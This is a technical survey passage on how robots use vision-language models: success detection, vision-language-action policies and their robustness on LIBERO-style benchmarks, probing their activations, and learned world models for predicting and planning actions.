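After 5 to 20 practice tasks, the system solved nearly all the test tasks in five simulated environments, including tasks with more objects than it had practised on. It did about as well as rules written by people. In one environment, the system had to discover that a button worked only when a balance held the same number of blocks on each side. A version that could use only object positions and similar data, without querying a VLM, couldn't reliably tell whether a jug was inside a coffee machine.

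VisualPredicator also did much better than ViLa, which tried to take blocks from the middle of a stack. But Liang and colleagues used a version of ViLa that didn't replan after each step, so the comparison leaves out one of ViLa's main strengths. VisualPredicator started with working movement skills, information about which objects were present and a way to tell whether each skill had succeeded. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) extended learned visual predicates to real robots. *ExoPredicator* (2025) built on VisualPredicator's method to learn more complex models of change, but simplified the perception problem.

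Learned rules can also be wrong. In *PDDL-ART* (2026), a VLM writes PDDL files from a demonstration. If a plan based on them fails, the VLM checks each precondition and effect of the failed action in images from both the demonstration and the attempt, then makes the smallest correction that accounts for the failure.

### Checking whether a step worked

SayCan chose each step as if the previous one had succeeded. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) added feedback to the language model's prompt after each action. A success detector reported whether the action had worked, and an object list showed what was in view. This feedback can reveal that the robot has dropped a mug, which SayPlan's simulator cannot do because it checks a plan against a stored map.

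In 120 trials in an office kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists raised it to 60.4%. The benefit was greatest when people deliberately made actions fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, while the version with both kinds of feedback completed 75%.

A person supplied the object lists in the kitchen, but the approach also worked with automatic feedback. On a tabletop robot, an object detector supplied the lists and simple rules judged success. The success rate rose from 20% to 90% with both kinds of feedback, and with either one alone, it rose to 40% to 45%.

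If the detector misses a success, the robot repeats an action unnecessarily. If it reports a success that didn't happen, the robot carries on as if the action had worked, for example by closing the dishwasher while the mug is on the floor.

A single image often can't show whether a step succeeded. If the gripper is empty, the robot may have placed the object, dropped it or never picked it up. In manufacturing tests for *VLM-DEWM* (2026), VLMs without a memory of earlier states consistently mistook a dropped object for a successful placement and moved on to the next step.

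Newer detectors therefore look at the whole attempt. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open 27-billion-parameter model to judge success from the instruction and ten video frames. On 268 recordings kept out of training, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2%. Always answering "success" would score 50%. All the test recordings came from one type of robot arm, the SO-101, so the model may do worse on others.

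Most vision-language models (VLMs) can describe an image of an unfinished task, but it is harder for them to tell how far along the task is. *PROGRESSLM* (January 2026) tested 14 VLMs and found that they couldn't reliably estimate progress from a single observation. A half-loaded dishwasher, for example, looks much the same whether a robot is filling it or emptying it.

Google tested Gemini Robotics ER 2 on two related video tasks. In progress classification, the model assigns each frame to one of five levels, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. Hansen and Xu report that it was 57.4% accurate, compared with 20% for random guessing, and scored higher than earlier Gemini Robotics models and competing general models. Some of the errors may be between neighbouring levels, which matter less than mistaking a half-finished task for a finished one.

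In moment finding, the model must identify the frame in which an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That error hardly matters for noticing that a dishwasher door has closed, but a robot that pours 50 ml of coffee per second and stops 0.96 seconds late will pour 48 ml too much.

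## Robot policies that turn images and words into movement

A planner can choose "pick up the mug" as the next step, but something still has to move the arm. SayCan did this with skills the robot had already learned, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the movement itself. Roboticists call a rule for choosing the next movement a policy, and a VLA is one kind of policy.

### From written plans to movement tokens

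Google's *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) turned images and other sensor readings into tokens and inserted them between the words of a language model's prompt. The largest version had 562 billion parameters. The model produced ordinary text, which separate policies turned into movement. When asked to fetch a bag of chips from a drawer, for example, it would write steps such as "open the top drawer" for those policies to carry out.

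A few months later, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, trained VLMs to write the movements too. RT-2 describes each movement with eight tokens. One indicates whether to stop, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, and one gives how far it should open. Every quantity except the first falls into one of 256 equal bins:

bin = 256 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), rounded down

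Suppose positions can change by up to 10 cm in either direction and rotations by up to 90°. A movement towards the mug could then look like this:

| Part of the movement | Value | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No | 0 |
| Forward | 3 cm | 166 |
| Left | −1 cm | 115 |
| Up | −5 cm | 64 |
| Rotation about the first axis | 0° | 128 |
| Rotation about the second axis | 0° | 128 |
| Rotation about the third axis | 30° | 170 |
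| Gripper opening | Fully open | 255 |

The model outputs "0 166 115 64 128 128 170 255", and software converts the numbers back into a movement. With these ranges, a position bin is 0.8 mm wide, so rounding shifts the position by at most 0.4 mm. Since the movement is now a string of tokens, the model can learn it the same way it learned to write captions. Generating movements this way is slow, however, and the largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced only one to three per second.

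### What web pretraining contributes

RT-2 learned from the same kind of robot recordings as RT-1, an earlier Google policy that wasn't built on a large VLM. On tasks from the recordings, the two did about equally well. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded in about 62% of trials and RT-1 in 32%. The researchers also gave both policies instructions that the recordings didn't cover, such as moving an object to a particular number or a picture of a celebrity. The largest RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these and RT-1 in 17%.

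RT-1 was also a far smaller network, so this comparison mixes the effect of size with that of web data. A cleaner test used one RT-2 design with 5 billion parameters, which succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar cases when training started from random weights and in 42% when it started from a VLM trained on web data.

RT-2 could identify which object an unfamiliar phrase referred to, but the web data didn't teach it any new motions. Its movements were still variations on those in the recordings. A VLM trained on thousands of captioned images of dishwashers may represent what a dishwasher is for without any information about how hard to pull the door.

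### Continuous movement by flow matching

Many newer VLAs keep the VLM but generate the movement with a second, smaller network, often called an action expert. For example, π0.5 (Physical Intelligence, 2025) first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". Its action expert then uses the VLM's internal activations to generate about a second of movement at once, instead of token by token.

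The expert learns by flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise into a movement:

1. Take a recorded movement A and a random list of numbers ε of the same length.
2. Mix them as x = τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 (all noise) and 1 (the recorded movement).
3. Train the expert to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε, given x, τ and the VLM's activations.
4. To act, start from new noise and repeatedly take a small step in the predicted direction.

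If a movement is a single number, 2 for 2 cm forward, and the noise is −1, the direction is 2 − (−1) = 3. Ten steps of 0.1 × 3 then lead from −1 to 2.

The random start is useful when more than one movement would work. Suppose a glass stands in front of the mug and people in the recordings reached around it on either side. A network trained to output a single best guess may average the two paths and hit the glass. With flow matching, some starting points lead to the left path and others to the right.

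### LIBERO-Plus

These models get very high scores on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four groups of tasks vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the length of the task. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the tasks at a time to find out how much of this success would survive. They moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, moved or added objects, and altered the lighting, the background textures and the image quality. These are the success rates for five of the ten models:

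| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |

Across all ten models, changing the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points and changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by 60, but rewording the instructions lowered them by only 25 and changing the background by 23.

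OpenVLA-OFT resists changes in the main camera's position partly because it has a second camera on the robot's wrist. The success rate of a version without that camera fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved. The full model's resistance doesn't quite show that it can cope with a new viewpoint, because the test did not change the wrist camera's mounting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

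In the layout tests, adding unrelated objects hardly affected several of the models, so they weren't grabbing whatever was in view. Moving the target hurt performance much more. The researchers conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is more than what it looks like. Combining two changes generally hurt performance more than the separate effects would predict if they were independent.

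### Neglected instructions

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so a policy that ignores the words performs just as well. A small drop in performance could therefore mean that the model understands many phrasings or that it ignores the instructions. Fei and colleagues ran two further experiments to distinguish these explanations.

In the first test, they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success hardly changed on the tasks that vary the object, but fell substantially on the long tasks. In the second, they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The second test is more informative because a blank instruction has no correct response, while a robot that fetches soup when asked for tomato sauce has clearly failed.

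Some models do respond to instructions, although *LIBERO-Plus* concludes in its abstract that models tend to ignore them completely. OpenVLA lost 50 points when the wording changed, which couldn't happen if the words had no effect on it. It seems to depend on the familiar wording.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on a similar set of changes. A model reached for the salad dressing along nearly the same path whether the instruction was to put it in the basket or just "xxx". When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. A model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when given both in one instruction.

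The three models scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, but some of their scores fell to zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. New colours, new backgrounds and rephrased instructions generally did less harm. π0.5 held up somewhat better than the other two models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its larger design and more varied training data. On the tasks that vary the goal, it succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, while the other two never succeeded. Objects also had to move about twice as far before it failed completely.

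### Why the words get lost

The simplest cause is that the scene gives the task away. According to Zhou and colleagues, a standard LIBERO test uses the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as a training task, with only tiny shifts in where things start. If a particular arrangement of bottles always comes with the instruction to pick up the salad dressing, then in the training data

P(movement | image, words) = P(movement | image)

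The words add nothing to the prediction, so training doesn't teach the model to use them. Similarly, if the bottle is always in the same place, the model can reach for that place just as successfully without looking for the bottle. A standard LIBERO score can't show whether a model is using either shortcut.

A second cause is that robot training can erase what the VLM learned earlier. Fine-tuning on robot recordings rewards only correct movements, and the recordings cover far fewer objects and phrases than the web. Driess and colleagues measured a related loss in PaLM-E. After training with images and robot data, the 12-billion-parameter version had lost 87% of its original performance on text-generation tasks, while the largest version had lost only 4%. VLAs tend to have a few billion parameters, so their losses are probably closer to those of the smaller version.

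The LIBERO failures don't prove that such a loss occurred, since a model with its knowledge intact would also learn to ignore redundant words. The loss should matter more when a robot hears a phrase that isn't in its recordings. Lost knowledge and redundant words also need different remedies. Recording the same scene with several instructions would make the words necessary, but it wouldn't by itself restore a concept the model had lost.

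### Scores in 2026

Newer policies are much less sensitive to a moved camera or a different starting pose. The models in this table trained on standard LIBERO recordings and had no practice with the changes in LIBERO-Plus:

| Model and date | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, October 2025 | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 69.6% |
| MCF-Proto, May 2026 | 69.7% | 66.0% | 80.1% | – |
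| ABot-M0, October 2026 | – | – | 83.9% | 80.0% |

The OpenVLA-OFT figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from the final version of the benchmark. MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), describes movements relative to a frame that it derives from the current image, instead of one fixed for the whole workspace. This makes the movements for reaching a mug more similar across starting poses, which probably explains why MCF-Proto scores twice as high as OpenVLA-OFT when the starting pose varies. The model did no better than the best earlier model on reworded instructions.

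*RoboSeed* (2026) reports the result for ABot-M0, which scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO, and cautions that the result doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all variations in language. The benchmark couldn't show this, because its 1,537 language variants all keep the original task (*DIVA*, 2026). A policy could therefore score 83.9% while mostly ignoring the words. Swapping the target would be a better test, but the newest scores don't include it. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark from November, compares each policy's score with its own score under normal conditions, which at least prevents a high starting score from hiding a large drop.

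Broader training data helps with the changes it covers. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, layouts and other conditions. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same software generated the recordings and the test, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of changes. Even with this training, the model succeeded in only 30.3% of trials with a different starting pose.

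### Reasoning in text before moving

One fix is to have the policy write down what it will do next. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA from Google DeepMind that writes short thoughts between its movements. If the task is to sort clothes by colour, it might write that it should move the gripper left, closer to the clothes. This splits the problem into two easier steps. The VLM turns the image and the instruction into a simple command, a task close to what it learned from web data, and the VLA then only has to turn that command into a movement.

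In one example, a humanoid robot packs objects into a bag. Its thoughts change from picking up a yellow tennis ball to putting it in the bag, so the model has in effect classified the first step as successful. Google DeepMind reports a sizable improvement in progress on a set of longer tasks when the thoughts were turned on. The thoughts also let a person see the robot's planned next step, although its movement may not follow from the written plan.

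The whole system was tested on changes like those in LIBERO-Plus, but with real robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives progress scores, which award partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| What changed | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| Background, lighting or distracting objects | 0.81 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.76 |
| Whole task and surroundings | 0.70 |
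| Movement needed, for example for a new starting position or object | 0.54 |

The model performed worst when it had to adapt its movements, which fits RT-2's finding that web data doesn't teach new motions. The wording tests used paraphrases, typing errors, other languages and instructions with more or less detail. Most of these changes keep the task the same, so the tests share some of the weakness of the LIBERO-Plus variants.

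Google DeepMind released the current version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Parada's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction* that the company tested it on over 200 tasks. Success rates ranged from 30% to 100% across tasks, and the robots finished 20% to 30% faster than with the previous version. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, the model packed car parts with a 96% success rate.

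None of these figures separates familiar objects and instructions from unfamiliar ones, so they can't be compared with the scores for version 1.5. Packing car parts in a factory is also a fairly predictable task. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page describes the model as able to adapt to unexpected tasks but gives no score for this.

### Predicting affordances before actions

Another repair makes the model commit to an object and a place before it moves. *AffordanceVLA* adds a network between the VLM and π0's action expert, and trains it to make three predictions:

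- **Which object.** It reconstructs a compressed picture of the target alone, without the rest of the scene.
- **Where to act.** It produces a heatmap of the places to touch, which is a form of part grounding.
- **How the object is shaped and placed.** It predicts a rough 3D shape, along with the object's rotation, size and position.

For each pixel of the heatmap, the training loss is

−[M log p + (1 − M) log(1 − p)]

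where M is 1 if the robot should touch that spot and 0 if it shouldn't, and p is the model's prediction. If the pixel is on the mug's handle and the model gives it 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the model gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. A policy that replays a memorised movement gets no credit here unless it also finds the handle.

Information flows only one way, from the VLM to the affordance network and from both to the action expert. This stops the model from fitting its affordance predictions to a familiar movement.

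AffordanceVLA's reported gain over π0 was 1.5% on standard LIBERO and 38.2% on LIBERO-Plus, as one would expect if the predictions mainly help when memorised positions no longer work. In two sets of real-world tests, the gains were 24.7% and 85.0%. But AffordanceVLA also trained on 8.8 million extra examples of locating objects and places to act, and its success rose steadily as that number grew, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the network's design.

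### Shielding the VLM

RT-2 already mixed web images and questions into the robot training to protect the VLM's knowledge. This raised success in unfamiliar conditions from 52% to 63% for the version with 55 billion parameters, but only from 42% to 44% for the smaller version.

An action expert can also harm the VLM, because it starts with random weights and training normally uses its large early errors to adjust both networks. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this slows training and impairs the transfer of web knowledge to the robot. They prevent the expert's errors from changing the VLM's weights, while still letting the expert read the VLM's activations. The VLM instead learns about movement by predicting movement tokens, much as RT-2 does, and continues to train on web data. When the robot acts, it discards the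 tokens and uses only the expert's continuous movement.

*AffordanceVLA* describes the same approach in π0.5 and its successor π0.7, which learn to predict outputs, such as movement tokens or bounding boxes, that the robot doesn't need when it acts.

The LIBERO-Plus results are weak evidence that predicting tokens helps. When the camera was moved, π0-FAST, which outputs movements as tokens, succeeded in 66.4% of trials, compared with 15.8% for π0, which uses flow matching without this protection. But when the instructions were reworded, their success rates were similar, at 63.3% and 61.0%. The protection can preserve the VLM's language knowledge, but the policy may still not use the instructions if the robot data makes them redundant.

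### What a VLA's activations contain

A policy could fail because it doesn't represent the state of the scene, or because it represents that state but bases its actions on something else. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of such states inside OpenVLA. They recorded its activations during LIBERO tasks that involve picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. They then trained probes on these activations to predict object states, such as whether one object is on another, and action states, such as whether the gripper is holding something.

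The probes were more than 90% accurate in most of the model's layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order. They connected the probes to a separate reasoning system, which could then monitor the predicates while the robot worked. In a kitchen robot, such a system could raise an alert when the model's activations indicate that the mug isn't in the gripper.

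This experiment doesn't establish that OpenVLA uses the predicates to choose its movements. In a familiar task, the bowl is always on the table at the start and on the plate at the end, so a probe could predict the relation correctly from how far the task has progressed. OpenVLA's score also fell from 76.5% to 1.1% when Fei and colleagues moved the camera. Either the information disappears from its activations when the camera moves or the policy doesn't use it properly, and probes trained under normal conditions can't show which.

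Testing whether a policy uses a piece of information requires changing that information and observing what the robot does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) identified activations in OpenVLA and π0 that corresponded to concepts such as speed and direction, and strengthened them while the robot was moving. The robot's behaviour changed accordingly, both in simulation and on a real arm, so these concepts influence movement. The equivalent test for an object relation would be to edit the activations to indicate that the bowl is already on the plate, then check whether the arm stops trying to put it there.

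## Predicting what an action will do

A classical planner predicts the result of an action from a rule, such as "after 'open-door', the door is open". Rules like this don't cover a door that stops halfway because a chair is in the way, or a mug that tips over when the gripper catches its rim. To predict such outcomes, a system needs a learned version of the world-model function s′ = f(s, a). A VLM might have learned one as a by-product of training. If it hasn't, developers can train a predictor for the purpose.

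### The Othello experiments

The clearest evidence that a sequence model can learn such a function unprompted comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games, written only as lists of squares such as "F5, D6, C3". The model received no board, rules or disc colours, but it learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time.

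To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to read the content of each square from its activations. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the model's representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which rules out the model recalling similar games.

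Simple linear probes had failed on this model, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model plays both sides in turn and stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. A linear probe trained with those labels was right about 99% of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong variable.

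To keep track of the board, the model has to apply the effect of every move, including the discs that flip, so it contains something equivalent to f. Othello makes this unusually easy because the list of moves completely determines the state and the same rules apply in every game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, and some models failed when a detour forced them off the usual route. Predicting the effects of actions in a kitchen is more like the Manhattan task than like Othello, and captioned photographs rarely show both an action and its result.

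### Testing VLMs for a predictor

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tested whether VLMs can predict the results of actions. A model can fail because it misreads the present state or because it doesn't know what the action does, so their benchmark, WM-ABench, tests perception and prediction separately. The perception questions cover position, time, motion, quantity and appearance. In the prediction questions, the model is given a state and an action and must choose which of several images comes next.

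The wrong images come from the same simulators as the right one. Some show the result of a different action from the same starting state, such as a mug pushed to the right instead of to the left. Others show the result of the same action from a different starting state. A model therefore can't find the right image by looking for the only plausible one.

The benchmark has more than 100,000 questions from six simulators. Among the main set of models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, Qwen2-VL did best, averaging 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Its prediction accuracy varied by action and simulator. In one simulator, it correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time and of lifting one 91.4% of the time, but its accuracy on pushing was close to chance. In another simulator, its score on dropping fell to 59.2%.

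The gap between models and people was largest when several actions or causes combined:

| Prediction task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Result of several navigation steps | 43.8% | 90.0% |
| Collision with more than one cause | 40.2% | 84.0% |
| Combined manipulation actions | 51.3% | 88.0% |

Gao and colleagues also tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on 100 questions per task. The newer models matched people at comparing sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 correctly predicted the results of steering in a driving simulator 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. The newer models scored 60% to 79% on collisions and sliding objects. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

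In an analysis that is likely to stay relevant for longer, the researchers tested whether misperception was the main cause of errors on physics questions. They took four models and kept only the questions where the model had identified the starting state correctly. Accuracy rose by at most 4.0 points, and for collisions it fell slightly in three of the four models. Misperception would have produced a much larger rise if it were the main problem, so most of the errors arose after perception. The format may account for some of them, since choosing between near-identical images is hard even for a model that can roughly predict the outcome.

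Colour also distorted the models' estimates of speed. They tended to rate blue objects as faster than green ones, although only their colour differed in the simulations. A robot with this bias would base its prediction of whether a rolling mug will reach the edge of the table partly on the mug's colour.

*ENACT* (2025), a later test with nearly 9,000 questions from simulated household tasks, tests models in two directions. In the forward version, the model receives a list of actions and must put shuffled images in the right order. In the inverse version, it receives the images in order and must sort the actions. Models did better on the inverse version, and they fell further behind people as the sequences got longer. Working out which action happened is easier because the model can see the states before and after it, while a robot choosing its next move can see only the state before.

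### Learning to predict text and images together

The alternative to looking for a predictor inside a VLM is to train one. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World with Language*, built an agent called Dynalang around the idea that language helps to predict what comes next. At each time step, Dynalang receives one image and one word or piece of a word. It compresses both into a state vector z and learns to predict the next one:

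zₜ₊₁ ≈ f(zₜ, aₜ)

A decoder turns each state vector back into an image, a piece of text and an expected reward, and training reduces the differences between these and the real ones.

If someone tells the agent that the plates are in the kitchen, the sentence has no immediate use. But when the agent later enters the kitchen and sees plates, a model that kept the sentence in its state predicts that image better than one that discarded it. Training therefore rewards the model for connecting "plates" with what plates look like and "kitchen" with where they are found. The agent learns to act by practising on sequences the model predicts instead of real ones.

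Dynalang learned to use language in a simulated home, including hints about where things were, explanations such as which bin opens with a pedal, and corrections when it went the wrong way. Because words and images enter the same predictor, it could also train on text alone beforehand. However, the home was a simple grid of squares, so its images were much simpler than those from a real robot's camera.

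### Planning towards a picture of the goal

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, predicts learned features of a scene rather than every pixel. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on details that hardly ever matter to the task, such as the glint on a wet glass. Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. This teaches the encoder to represent what is predictable about a scene and drop the rest.

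Internet video doesn't record a robot's commands, so Meta then trained a second network to predict how a robot's actions change those features. According to *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (2026), V-JEPA 2's encoder has over one billion parameters and its predictor about 300 million. The predictor needed less than 62 hours of robot video.

To act, the system receives a photograph of the desired result and encodes it as z_goal. It then looks for the action whose predicted features ẑ are closest to that goal:

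cost = Σᵢ |ẑᵢ − z_goal,ᵢ|

The planner finds the action by the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. It draws 800 random actions, predicts the result of each, keeps the ten with the lowest cost, and draws the next 800 from near those ten. Choosing one movement takes ten rounds, or 8,000 predictions.

This planner looks only one step ahead, so it has trouble when the robot must do something that doesn't make the scene look more like the goal. If the goal photograph shows the mug in the rack, moving the gripper away from the mug to open the dishwasher may seem to take the robot further from the goal. V-JEPA 2 addresses this by using photographs of intermediate goals. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) points out that a single pick-and-place task needs two of these in addition to the final photograph, and that the system switches between them on a fixed schedule. Someone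 has to take these photographs in the actual scene, with the objects arranged as the robot is supposed to arrange them.

*Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* also tested a VLM without a trained predictor or a search. The VLM read the object and gripper positions from the image and wrote the next movement directly, with a short record of earlier practice in its prompt. Its movements ended closer to the target with any of three separately collected records than with no record. A VLM can evidently correct some of its expectations from a few observed results without changing its weights.

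### Planning towards a goal in words

Grounded World Model (GWM) removes the need for goal photographs. It starts from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model trained to find videos that match a piece of text. This model turns a video clip into detailed features, then condenses them into a single vector that it can compare with a sentence's vector. Li and colleagues froze the model and trained only a predictor, which uses the current image and a proposed movement to predict the features of the next few moments of video. The frozen model can then condense these predicted features and compare them with a sentence, as it does for a real clip.

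For the instruction "put the red mug in the rack", one planning step works like this:

1. **Propose.** A separate program supplies candidate action sequences. Suppose there are three.
2. **Draw.** Software renders the robot's arm at five future moments of each sequence, as the camera would see it, on a black background. These five pictures and the current image tell the predictor what the arm will do.
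3. **Predict.** The predictor outputs the features of the resulting clip for each sequence, including what happens to the objects.
4. **Score.** The frozen model condenses each prediction into a vector z of length one and does the same for the instruction, giving g. The cost is −(z · g), the negative of their cosine similarity.
5. **Execute.** The robot carries out the sequence with the lowest cost, or the first part of it, then repeats the process with a new image.

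Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If g is (0.8, 0.6), the scores could be:

| Predicted result | z | Cosine similarity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug in the rack | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Red mug beside the dishwasher | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Glass in the rack | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The robot executes the first sequence. If the instruction changes to "put the glass in the rack", the three predictions stay the same and only g changes. The training data therefore needs no instructions, only video with a record of the robot's movements.

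In GWM's simulated tests, a robot had to move a particular cube onto a particular picture, following instructions that required general knowledge, for example about animals or landmarks. GWM completed 87% of 288 held-out tasks with new pictures, cube colours and wording. Ten robot policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22% on these tasks, and the best reached 47%, although they had averaged 90% on the training tasks. These policies still made clean pick-and-place movements but chose the wrong cube or destination, much like the VLAs that reached for a memorised bottle.

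The comparison suits GWM's design. The held-out tasks used the same 12 movements as the training tasks, and GWM's planner only had to choose from 12 recorded movements, while the other policies had to produce the movement themselves. GWM still needed its predictor to choose well. When the researchers removed it and scored the pictures of the arm directly, success fell to 9%, about what a random choice among 12 would give.

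Replacing the predicted future with the true one raised success on the held-out tasks to 93%, so a perfect predictor would add only six points. With the true futures, a smaller, 2-billion-parameter version of the embedding model reached just 33%, so it often couldn't tell which clip matched the instruction even when every clip was accurate. The format of the actions given to the predictor mattered as much. When a learned encoder supplied them as numbers instead of pictures, the system solved 74% of the training tasks but only 24% of the held-out ones.

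Li and colleagues then trained a new predictor on recordings of real robots and more simulations. On a real arm, with an unfamiliar viewpoint and new objects, it completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place subtasks, about the same as the 52 completed by a conventional planner that used Gemini Robotics-ER to locate objects. As before, other software proposed the grasps and paths, and GWM chose among them. In a task where GWM itself had to guide the search for a precise contact, pushing a named cube at least 3 cm without disturbing the others, it succeeded 51% of the time.

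### World action models

GWM predicts what follows from a movement that some other program proposed. A world action model generates the future and the movement together. If o is the current image, ℓ the instruction, v the future video and a the robot's actions, a VLA learns P(a | o, ℓ), whereas a world action model learns

P(v, a | o, ℓ) = P(v | o, ℓ) × P(a | v, o, ℓ)

The first factor is the probability of a video that shows the task being done, such as a hand lifting the mug into the rack. Any recording of people doing housework helps a model learn this factor. The second is the probability of the robot movements that match the video. Only this factor needs robot recordings, which are scarce.

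Runway, a company known for video generation, released Praxis-1 with open weights on 11 November 2026. The model has 27 billion parameters and generates video and actions by diffusion, a method closely related to flow matching. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 42.9%, Cosmos3 Nano in 36.8% and π0.5 in 28.0%.

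With that many attempts, the 3.3-point gap between Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between Praxis-1 and π0.5, a VLA from 2025, is too large for that. All the models failed more than half the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting video, since the models also differ in size, age and training data.

Runway favors this approach because video is plentiful. In its *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), policies first trained on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 cm after fine-tuning, compared with 16.0 cm for policies first trained on video of remotely operated robots. The two sources were therefore about equally useful in this test. But 16 cm is twice the width of a mug, and a difference between the sources might appear only once policies become more precise.

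*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) measured the contribution of video pretraining more directly. In one of the designs it tested, the success rate on LIBERO was 97.5% when the main network started from a pretrained video generator and 84.4% when it started from random weights. On LIBERO's long tasks, the rates were 94.0% and 65.8%. Pretraining on video didn't make the policy robust, though. The pretrained version scored only 55.6% under the changed conditions of LIBERO-Plus, even after twice as much training.

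### Kairos and the effect of more video

Other world action models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus. *Kairos*, from June 2026, reported these results for models that included two VLAs:

| Model | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Instruction | Layout | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.8% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| ACoT-VLA | 96.6% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Kairos | 95.5% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
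| Kairos-joint | 95.9% | 74.6% | 95.3% | 83.8% | 90.8% |

*Kairos* (2026) reports that its model was fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus, so it had been trained on the kinds of change in the test. These scores are therefore not comparable with ABot-M0's 80.0%, which was achieved without such training. The advantage over the best VLA is only one to three points, and π0.5 did better when the arm started in a different pose or the layout changed, where one might expect a model that predicts motion to do best.

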